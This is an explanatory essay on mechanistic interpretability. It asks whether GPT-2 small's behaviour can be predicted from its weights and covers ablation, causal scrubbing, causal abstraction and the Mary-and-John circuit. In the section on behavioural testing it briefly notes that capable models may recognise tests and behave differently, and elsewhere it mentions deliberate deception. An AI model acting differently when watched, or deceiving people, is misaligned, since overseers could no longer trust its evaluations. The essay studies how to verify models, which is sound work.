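# Can a GPT-2-scale language model be understood well enough to predict its behaviour from its internals?

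## What would it mean to predict a language model from its internals?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce a longer passage, a computer picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI introduced in 2019. Researchers who want to know how language models work internally often study the smallest of the four, GPT-2 small.

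OpenAI's engineers wrote the training procedure, but not the rules that the finished model follows. Training sets some 124 million numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine everything the model computes. Anyone can download the weights, but they come without an explanation. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's weights and internal activity produce its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it.

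Predicting a language model from its internals means working out its outputs from something more compact than the full calculation, either a description in human concepts and steps or a mathematical argument about the weights. The prediction must also cover inputs on which nobody has run the model. Without these requirements, prediction would be trivial, because anyone with the weights could work out GPT-2 small's next output exactly by running the model by hand, with more than a hundred million multiplications per token. The usual alternative to predicting from internals is a behavioural test, which runs the model on chosen inputs and looks only at the outputs.

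### How GPT-2 small computes its output

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of web pages. WebText held 8 million pages, or 40 gigabytes of text, which OpenAI found by following links that Reddit users had rated well (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). OpenAI trained the model to predict each word from all the words before it. No one had to label the text, because the correct answer is always the word that comes next on the page.

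GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Its first step looks up each token in a table and retrieves a list of 768 numbers, then adds another 768 numbers that encode the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each of the twelve layers updates it twice:

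- stream after attention = stream + outputs of the layer's 12 attention heads
- stream after the layer = stream after attention + output of the layer's MLP

An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. At each position it computes three vectors of 64 numbers from the stream, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, and gives larger weights to positions whose keys match more strongly. The weights add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, converts it back to 768 numbers and adds it to the stream. When researchers say a head attends to a word, they mean the word's position receives a large weight.

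An MLP (multilayer perceptron) contains 3,072 neurons and works at each position separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the stream, then applies a function that keeps large positive values and pushes most negative ones close to zero. It multiplies its own fixed pattern of 768 numbers by the result and adds the product to the stream. An activation is any number the model computes while processing a particular input, whether in a neuron, a head or the stream.

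After the twelfth layer, the model compares the vector at the last position with the table entry of every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

The parts only add to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the starting value, twelve attention outputs and twelve MLP outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this view as central to mechanistic interpretability, since it lets researchers divide a computation into the contributions of single components. The division is imperfect because a normalisation step rescales the stream before each part reads it, and later parts respond to what earlier parts have added.

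The sizes below follow *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, an online calculator, and the model documentation of the company MosaicML.

| Part of GPT-2 small | How many | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token table, used for input and output | 50,257 tokens × 768 numbers | 38.6 million |
| Position table | 1,024 positions × 768 numbers | 0.8 million |
| Attention heads | 12 layers × 12 = 144 | 28.3 million |
| MLP neurons | 12 layers × 3,072 = 36,864 | 56.7 million |
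| Normalisation steps | 25 | 0.04 million |
| Whole model | | 124,439,808 |

OpenAI at first miscounted the total as 117 million. Some later papers still use the wrong figure, including *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

### Features, circuits, ablation and superposition

A single example can introduce most of the terms researchers use to describe a model's internals. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues a sentence that introduces two people and then repeats one of the names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A simple procedure would get the right name by finding the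 names in the sentence, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this name has already occurred". *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* also gives the examples "this text is Python code" and "this token is the last one in the phrase Eiffel Tower", but calls the notion fuzzy. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a pattern of activations counts as a feature only if it correlates with the property and strengthening or suppressing it changes the model's output.

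A circuit is a hypothesis about which internal parts and connections of a model carry out one behaviour, and it can be wrong or incomplete. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary-and-John task. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output.

Ablation is one way to check it. A researcher replaces the activity of one part of the model with something uninformative and sees how the output changes. The simplest replacement is zero, but it is arbitrary, and later parts of the model may depend on the usual level of activity. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results, so they used the part's average activity over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name occurred twice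 and keeps the rest, such as the fact that a name belongs in this position.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting them overlap. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. If the model uses these extra directions, a single neuron will help represent several unrelated things, and a list of what each neuron does will not explain much. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis, and researchers dispute how much of the difficulty it explains.

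### Two things that "interpretable" can mean

An interpretable model of GPT-2's size can mean two things. The first is GPT-2 small itself, explained after training. Researchers take its weights as given and have to find the structure in a network that nobody designed to be readable.

Or they may mean a new model of similar ability, built so that its computation is easier to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took this approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained GPT-2-style transformers but forced most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao hopes to produce an interpretable GPT-1 this way and learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Gao and colleagues estimate that their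 sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability. They also trained the models only on Python code, so none could replace GPT-2 small for generating English text. Although the models were built to be interpretable, OpenAI acknowledged in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that large parts of their computation remain uninterpreted.

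A correct account of a purpose-built model predicts that model's behaviour. It applies to GPT-2 small only if the two models compute in the same way, which similar outputs do not guarantee. Some methods try to connect the two kinds of model. Gao and colleagues, for instance, also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations, so that the readable sparse model could stand in for the ordinary one. Using such a stand-in still requires separate evidence that it matches the original.

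### What a behavioural test can and cannot show

A single bad output is enough to prove that a model can fail. Good outputs prove much less, and simple statistics fix how much.

Suppose a tester runs the model on 3,000 inputs drawn at random from some source and sees no failures. If the true failure rate on inputs from that source is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This is about 0.05 when *p* is 1 in 1,000 and smaller when *p* is higher, so the tester can rule out rates above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure rule out only rates above 3/*n*. A model that handles a million requests a day could therefore pass all 3,000 tests and still fail close to a thousand times a day. To rule out rates above one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

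More computing time can improve that number, but the result will still hold only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tested ones. Wang and colleagues made their 100,000 sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The error rate of 0.7% is a very good estimate for sentences from those templates, but at best a guess for a sentence with three names or one in the middle of a long letter. The sampling argument gives no guarantee if someone is searching for inputs that make the model fail.

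No one could test a language model on every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 2.5 billion possible two-token inputs, which is few enough to test. There are 127 trillion three-token inputs, and the number of twenty-token inputs, each about a sentence long, has 95 digits.

Testing also doesn't show what causes a model's outputs. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with the same outputs on a test may compute them very differently, one by a robust method and the other by a shortcut that happens to work on the test inputs. They add that more capable models may recognise a test and behave differently during it. There is little reason to worry about test recognition in GPT-2 small, so the main reasons to look inside a model of its size are rare inputs, unfamiliar inputs and hidden shortcuts. Testing is still useful because it is fast, takes few resources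 and needs no theory of the model. For many uses, a measured failure rate on realistic inputs is what one wants to know.

### Five grades of prediction

Claims to predict a model from its internals can range from weak to strong, so it helps to sort them into five grades.

An account of the internals meets Grade 1 if it was worked out from examples of one task and correctly predicts the model's output on more examples of the same kind. The Mary-and-John sentences fit here. This grade is weak because an English speaker who has never looked inside GPT-2 small can predict "Mary" every time and be right in 99.3% of cases, so knowledge of the internals deserves credit only for what it adds to that guess.

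Grade 2 covers the same task on new inputs, such as longer sentences, names in a different order, or distracting material at the start. The account must let us predict whether the model will still get the answer right.

A grade 3 prediction identifies a failure nobody has yet seen. The internal account implies that the model will go wrong on a particular kind of input, even though nothing in its past behaviour suggests this, and a run then confirms it. Gao and colleagues supply a small example. One of their models determines how many brackets to close in a Python list by averaging a signal over the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Neither the English speaker nor a Python programmer would have guessed this without the internal account.

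Grade 4 is predicting the model's output on any text from its training distribution, meaning the kinds of text it was trained on, each appearing as often as it did in training. For GPT-2 small, this includes recipes, match reports, forum arguments, bits of code and whatever else people linked to on Reddit. An account of a few chosen tasks is no longer enough, because no one can say beforehand which parts of the model the next page will involve. Within this grade, predicting the probabilities of all 50,257 tokens is harder than predicting only the most likely next token. The "arbitrary inputs" of Sharkey and colleagues go beyond this grade, since they include strings that no web page contains.

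Grade 5 is a bound or an estimate derived without running the model. A bound is a guaranteed limit, such as a maximum failure rate on some class of inputs. A mechanistic estimate predicts the model's average behaviour from its weights instead of from sample runs. Olah (2023) explains the appeal in *Interpretability Dreams*. Machine learning normally deals in averages over a distribution, while safety calls for claims about the worst case, such as "a model will never lie". Olah notes that statements about the behaviour of small enough circuits become questions of mathematical reasoning, but calls extending this to a whole model highly speculative.

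The grades are only roughly ordered. Somebody might prove a bound for one narrow behaviour without understanding the rest of the model, and an estimate of an average can be accurate without helping to predict any single output. At the first four grades, researchers still need behavioural tests, because they have to run the model to find out whether a prediction is right. Only at the fifth could a sound argument from the weights establish a prediction without a run.

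### Why researchers try this on a small model

GPT-2 small takes up about half a gigabyte at four bytes per weight, so it fits on any laptop. A researcher can look up every weight, record every activation and ablate each of the 144 attention heads in turn. Some kinds of part can all be examined by hand. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), researchers manually inspected the features most closely tied to each head. They found mostly single words and word pairs in the earliest layers, more complex concepts in the middle layers and a good deal of grammatical adjustment in the last layers.

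However, inspecting a model's weights is not enough to understand them. Looking at each weight for one second would take a reader almost four years without sleep and teach them little, because in an ordinary model the same weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many individual weights can be explained on their own in models whose weights are mostly zero, but not in ordinary models.

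Smaller models would be easier to study. The one-layer model in *TinyStories* (2023) has no later layers that change the output of its attention heads, so the heads' roles may be clearer. But it writes only short, simple stories. GPT-2 small learned from text on the open web, including names, quotations, facts and code that no researcher selected for convenience. It is about the smallest widely studied model where an explanation of the internals would have to cover ordinary written language.

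Failure to predict GPT-2 small's behaviour would tell researchers more about larger models than success would. If they cannot account for 124 million parameters that they are free to inspect and alter, it is hard to see how the same methods would account for a model thousands of times larger. Success might not carry over, because more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that defy simple description, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Today's commercial models, unlike GPT-2 small, have also been trained to follow instructions and act on a user's behalf. Some of the behaviours that people most want to predict, such as deliberate deception, may not occur in GPT-2 small at all.

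## How can one tell whether an explanation matches what the model does?

A description can predict a model's outputs without describing how the model produces them, as the English speaker's guess of "Mary" does. Researchers therefore also test an explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely it matches the computation the model performs. They change the model's internal activity and check whether the output responds as it should if the explanation is right. Some changes should leave the output the same, and others should alter it in a particular way.

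The simplest tests check only which parts of the model matter. More demanding tests check what information each part carries, or whether someone could predict a part's activity from a written description of it.

### Removing a part of the model

A researcher who ablates an attention head usually replaces its output in one of three ways:

- Zero ablation uses zeros.
- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of texts.
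- Resample ablation uses the head's output on a different text, which the researcher picks at random.

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the case for resampling. Calling a head irrelevant to a task usually means that it carries no information about the current input that the task needs, not that the model would run just as well without it. Resampling tests this claim because it keeps the head's activity in its usual range and breaks only the link to the current input. Replacing the activity with zero or its average may produce a value that never normally occurs. For example, a neuron that only ever outputs −1 or +1, each equally often, has an average of 0, which training has not prepared the later layers to handle.

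Gao and colleagues, who used mean ablation on their sparse models, reply that unnatural values should harm a circuit much more often than they help it, so the resulting score would be too low rather than too high. They also ablated the parts they considered important and confirmed that performance collapsed. Their averages came from the whole training distribution, which makes the test a little harder than the one Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small, because such averages no longer contain the information that a name comes next. An even harder test is adversarial ablation, in which the researcher searches for the most damaging replacement.

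A drop in performance after an ablation is weak evidence by itself. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examined zero ablation of single heads in GPT-2 small on a copying task. One of the model's 144 heads will show the largest drop even if the differences are due to chance. The paper therefore compares that drop with the drops from ablating random heads and other heads in the same layer, on inputs that were not used to choose the head. It also requires a performance measure that starts above its minimum, since accuracy already at its minimum cannot fall further. The paper also found it worth checking that the code removes what the researcher intends.

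### Necessary, sufficient and complete

A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when the researcher ablates everything else. A part is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) turns sufficiency into a score. Let m(M) be the whole model's performance on the task, m(C) its performance with only the circuit intact, and m(∅) its performance with everything ablated. Then

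faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

In this formula, "faithfulness" means a single score, which is narrower than the general idea. The paper's completeness score comes from the reverse experiment, in which the researcher ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. If the circuit contains everything that contributes to the behaviour, none of the behaviour should remain. A perfect circuit therefore scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

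A circuit can be sufficient without being complete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A model receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the model outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. A alone reproduces the model's output when B is set to zero, and B alone does so when A is set to zero. Each part is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and only the circuit containing both is complete. Someone who found only A would wrongly expect the model to fail whenever A fails.

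Large models have this kind of redundancy too. Researchers have seen other parts compensate for an ablated one, which they call the hydra effect. An ablation that leaves the output unchanged therefore does not prove that the ablated part was unused.

### How much of the loss does an explanation recover?

Many papers sum up their tests in one figure, loss recovered. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. A probability of 1 means a loss of 0, and lower probabilities mean higher losses. Training reduces the average loss over many tokens. The formula is

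loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with explanation) / (ablated loss − model loss)

"Loss with explanation" is the model's loss when an explained version of its activity replaces the original. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the formula to sparse autoencoders, which are small extra networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features. An autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and one that reproduces the activations perfectly scores 100%.

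Suppose the ablated loss is 10.0, the loss with the explanation is 3.35 and the original model's loss is 3.0. The score is (10.0 − 3.35) / (10.0 − 3.0), or 95%. It is this high mostly because the ablated model is so bad. A loss of 10.0 is barely better than the 10.8 a model would get by giving each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability. A model that used only how common each token is would close a good part of the gap between 10.0 and 3.0.

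An explanation that falls short by 0.35 nats can still omit much of what the model has learned. If the shortfall is spread evenly across tokens, it lowers the typical probability of the right token from 5.0% to 3.5%. But the explained version could also match the original on nineteen tokens out of twenty, give the right token about 1/1,100 of its original probability on the twentieth, and still score 95%. Rare names and facts could be among the tokens it gets wrong.

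The score also depends on the baseline. If the ablated loss were 5.0 instead of 10.0, the same explanation would score 82.5%. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports the added loss itself as its main measure. Ablating the residual stream raises the loss far more than ablating one layer's output, so the same added loss looks smaller as a percentage in the residual stream. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, treats a good balance between accurate reconstruction and few active features as necessary but not sufficient.

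### Do ablation scores favour the better circuit?

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits on four language tasks, including the Mary-and-John task. They scored each circuit on 100 prompts by ablating everything outside it and measuring how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. On 100 new prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the full model's answer or, for one task, a correct answer. With resample ablation, the better-scoring circuit did worse on the new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on which of four automatic search methods had found the circuits.

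The choice of ablation could matter even more. In one task, the model has to complete a range of years with a later year. Geng and colleagues made variants of a published circuit for this task by swapping some of its parts for others. Resampling ranked 4.4% of the pairs of variants in the wrong order, and zero ablation 53.4%, which is about chance. When zero ablation got the order wrong, the circuit it ranked higher did about 25 percentage points worse on the new prompts. For variants of the Mary-and-John circuit, the error rates were 6.1% with resampling, 19.5% with zeros and 24.7% with means.

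Geng and colleagues attribute part of this to ablating the rest of the model, which changes the circuit's inputs. A circuit can therefore score well because it still works with the replacements. When they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent cases, 96 of the rankings reversed. However, their criterion for the "better" circuit also relies on resample ablation. The study shows that ablation scores often disagree, but it cannot establish which circuit is closer to the model's normal computation.

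### Copying activity from one input to another

Activation patching tests what information a part of the model carries. The researcher starts with two inputs that should lead to different outputs, such as the Mary-and-John sentence, which ends "John gave a drink to", and a copy that ends "Mary gave a drink to". They run the model on the second sentence and save one head's output, then run it on the first sentence with the saved output in place of that head's own. If the prediction shifts from "Mary" towards "John", the head carries information that helps decide between the names. Resample ablation does the same with a random second input, to destroy information instead of transferring it.

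*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" as other names for activation patching. Researchers often use the term interchange intervention when they make the same swap in the network and in a proposed algorithm and compare the results. This comparison is the core of causal abstraction, a formal definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm.

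Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level system, here the network, H is the high-level algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The map ω translates i into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. For every intervention that ω covers, running the network with the intervention and translating the result must give the same values as running the algorithm with the translated intervention.

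In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the algorithm takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, then outputs 1 if both checks gave the same answer. In the matching network, two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Their values are equal exactly when the first two inputs are equal, so τ maps this pair of neurons to the first check. Another pair does the same for the last two inputs.

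On the input (0, 0, 0, 1), the checks disagree and the output is 0. Copying in the values of the first pair of neurons from a run on (1, 0, 0, 0), where the first two inputs differ, corresponds to changing the algorithm's first check to "unequal". Both checks now agree, so the output should become 1, and the network's translated output does. Nobody can try every such swap on a language model, so researchers sample pairs of inputs and report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm.

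### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, the method that Redwood Research proposed, tests a whole explanation at once by making every replacement that the explanation permits. Suppose a model takes three numbers. According to the explanation, part A detects whether the first number is above 3, part B detects whether the second is, and part D combines them into "at least one is". The third number and part C supposedly do not matter. The test then goes as follows:

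1. Pick a reference input at random, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each part with a role in the explanation, pick another input at random on which that role has the same value. For A, (8, 0, 4) will do, because 8 is also above 3.
3. For the parts that supposedly do not matter, pick any input at all.
4. Do the same for whatever feeds into each important part, until the procedure reaches the model's inputs. Then compute the output from this mixture.
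5. Repeat many times and compare the average loss with the original model's.

If the explanation is right, the mixture should work about as well as the original. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the result as an intervention on every connection in the network. One of Redwood Research's own tests combined up to 51 inputs in a single run. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out that complicated explanations require an impractical amount of computation, because the number of paths through a network grows exponentially.

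*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, ranks causal scrubbing as more permissive than full causal abstraction. Scrubbing makes only changes that should preserve the behaviour, so it never checks whether the output changes correctly when a variable takes a new value. The order is less clear in practice, because tests of causal abstraction usually cover a few variables, while scrubbing covers the whole explanation.

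Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Their explanation covered which three heads delivered the answer and how those heads got their information. Two versions that included only some of the detail recovered 88% and 84% of the model's performance, and the full version recovered 72%. On this scale, 0% is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers, so the percentages are not comparable with scores based on ablation.

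The second case was induction, in which the model continues a repeated sequence by predicting B after "A B … A". In a two-layer model, the usual simple account of how attention heads do this recovered only 35% of the effect. The figure rose to 86% when Redwood Research let information flow along several further paths. The test was useful here because it showed how much a widely accepted explanation left out.

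An explanation can score highly under scrubbing and still be wrong. Scrubbing cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. It can also give too high a score to an explanation that ignores a part of the model that works against the behaviour. In the Mary-and-John circuit, for example, some heads reduce the probability of the name that other heads promote.

Redwood Research itself became less confident. A few months later, one of the researchers wrote of being "pretty confused" about what the percentages meant. According to another comment in the same discussion, Buck Shlegeris came to doubt that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy size, and now prefers to judge techniques by whether they help with a practical task. Another researcher replied that an explanation of a small network for modular arithmetic had held up quite well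 under scrubbing.

### Replacing activity with numbers from a written explanation

Causal scrubbing still takes every activation from the model itself. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao describes a test that uses estimated activations instead. Researchers write down when a feature is active, for example "inside a quotation". Someone who has only this description then estimates how strongly the feature should respond at each token. The researchers replace the real activations with these estimates and measure how much the model's performance drops.

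This test is hard to pass with a vague description. "Inside a quotation" may fit every text on which the feature responds strongly, yet not predict how strongly it will respond on the next token or explain why it sometimes responds outside quotations. Later layers use the exact numbers, so small errors in thousands of features can add up. The test is also close to what prediction from internals requires, because the description has to supply information that would otherwise come from running the model.

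### Several explanations can pass the same test

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could run every possible circuit on its own. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the output perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations, giving about 45,500 explanations in total.

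Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network. An algorithm can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by looking separately for "first only" and "second only". They tested two candidate algorithms and found that both could be located in the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, in 159 ways in total.

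Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, at least up to four gates, so a model with many tasks might have fewer valid explanations. But in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These are all toy networks, and nobody can count every explanation for GPT-2 small.

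Choosing the simplest explanation does not always identify what the model does. Méloux and colleagues found that this criterion left more than one explanation for their networks. In the two-part model above, the circuits "A only" and "B only" are equally simple and each reproduces the output on its own, but the model uses both parts.

More varied interventions can settle that case. If a researcher forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1. The "B only" explanation implies an output of 0, so it fails. Forcing B to 1 rules out "A only" in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both parts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends richer interventions for this reason, but acknowledges that in a large network no one knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

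Someone who only wants predictions might not care which explanation is true, and Méloux and colleagues treat this position as reasonable. It works as long as the explanations that fit the tested inputs make the same predictions for new ones. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is little room for those predictions to differ. For GPT-2 small, almost every input is untested, and explanations that fit the same sample equally well can diverge outside it. Simplified models that match the original on familiar data but fail on new data are a practical example of this problem.

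### When the translation does the work

Causal abstraction depends on τ, the translation between activations and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if researchers allow any translation, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, which makes the test trivial. The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that each layer has, for each output, some activation that produces it. It also assumes a countable set of inputs and enough neurons, suitably arranged, to match the algorithm's steps.

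Roughly, the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently flexible translation can recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer and choose an activation that makes the network output that answer. The translation is then running the algorithm, with very little contribution from the network.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like the Mary-and-John ones and Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm determined which of two orders the names came in and picked the answer accordingly. With a flexible non-linear translation, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. They trained the translation on one set of examples and measured accuracy on others, so simple memorisation does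 not explain the result.

If the translation can use any map, it may find structure that isn't there. Allowing only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend them, removes much of this problem. When Sutter and colleagues did this, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect score. But the restriction assumes that models store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they sometimes do not, so a researcher who uses only linear maps may miss real structure.

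Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) showed, in theory and in experiments, that some of them can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable the researcher is looking for. In the same paper, somewhat more expressive maps produced a false pathway in which the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

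Geiger and colleagues argue that the best way to decide which translations to allow is to look at generalisation and prediction. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is compatible with this, because it proves that a perfect translation exists but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on unseen inputs. Their held-out sentences were of the same kind as the training sentences, so a translation that also worked on quite different sentences would be stronger evidence.

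### Comparing the model with random networks

A random network makes a good control because it has learned no algorithm to discover. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of brain locations they tested.

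The paper applies the idea to probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property off a model's activations. It trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model from Google. In every layer the probes did much better than guessing. The paper then repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The *p*-value, which is small if random networks rarely do as well, is

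p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (number of random networks + 1)

By this test, no layer of the trained model was significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were significantly better. This is because much of the information is already in the words. A random network scrambles the words but does not erase them, so a probe can still detect "terrible" or "wonderful".

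Some findings survive this control. Probes that located places on a map from a Pythia model's activations did clearly better on the final layers than on random networks, although most of the signal was again present in the token table. In that case the comparison shows how much the trained layers add. Such controls also take little compute. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the usual 5% significance threshold, and researchers can often use simpler alternatives, such as shuffling the labels or resetting a single block of the network.

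Beating a random network is a weak test, as the paper stresses. It shows that training produced something relevant, but several incompatible explanations of the trained model may pass the same test. A probe also shows only that information is present, and the model may never use it.

### A score of zero on the hardest tests

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, Gao writes that the strongest available metrics give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques", so researchers use weaker ones. On a scale like loss recovered, zero means that the model performs no better with the explanation in place than with the explained part removed. An explanation can contain true statements and still score zero, because errors in different parts can compound until nothing useful reaches the output.

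Gao regards weaker tests as a way to make progress, because a test on which every technique scores zero cannot show which one is ahead. Every high score in the literature therefore comes from a weaker test, and means little unless that test is named. Gao and colleagues report that their own circuits pass mean ablation but are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. In early trials, even one of scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to meet.

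Gao also sees an incentive problem, because researchers who adopt a stricter test will get results that look no better than older ones. A shared standard would help, and Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms. No technique has yet produced an explanation of a whole language model that could replace the model under the strictest tests. Predicting the model's output on any ordinary text would require roughly such an explanation.

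## How much of GPT-2 small has been explained?

Researchers have explained parts of GPT-2 small, usually one behaviour at a time. The best-known example is the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences, which Wang and colleagues published in 2022. They called the task indirect object identification, because the missing word is the indirect object of "gave", the person who receives the drink. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* calls this circuit the most studied in any language model, and researchers have used it as a test case for many later methods.

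### The Mary-and-John circuit

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference. A logit is a token's score before it is converted to a probability. The right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

The researchers found the circuit with a technique called path patching. It resembles activation patching, but changes only what one head sends along a chosen route, such as straight to the output. They replaced that signal with the one the head produced on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, the route had carried something the task needs. They looked first for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back to the names in the original sentence.

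The search produced 26 heads in seven classes. Researchers number layers and heads from 0, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads | 9 | Detect that a name has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
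| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name that the name movers copy |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the steps are as follows:

1. At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". The induction heads get the same information by another route. They attend to the word after the first "John", where a previous token head has recorded which word came before.
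2. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pick up the information that this name is a repeat. Their output changes the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John".
3. The name movers attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The evidence for the last step is good. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending only to a given name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

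Wang and colleagues were less sure about the second step, in which the S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for which name was repeated and one for where it first appeared. The position signal had the larger effect, but they could not work out what it encoded. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* solved this in 2024 by finding three features in layer 5 that depended on whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after the word "and".

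The researchers checked this by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered sentences. When they changed every name and added filler text in two places, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", this preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where zero ablation of those outputs scores 0%. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it preserved only 43%. The original account gave no reason to expect the word between the names to matter so much.

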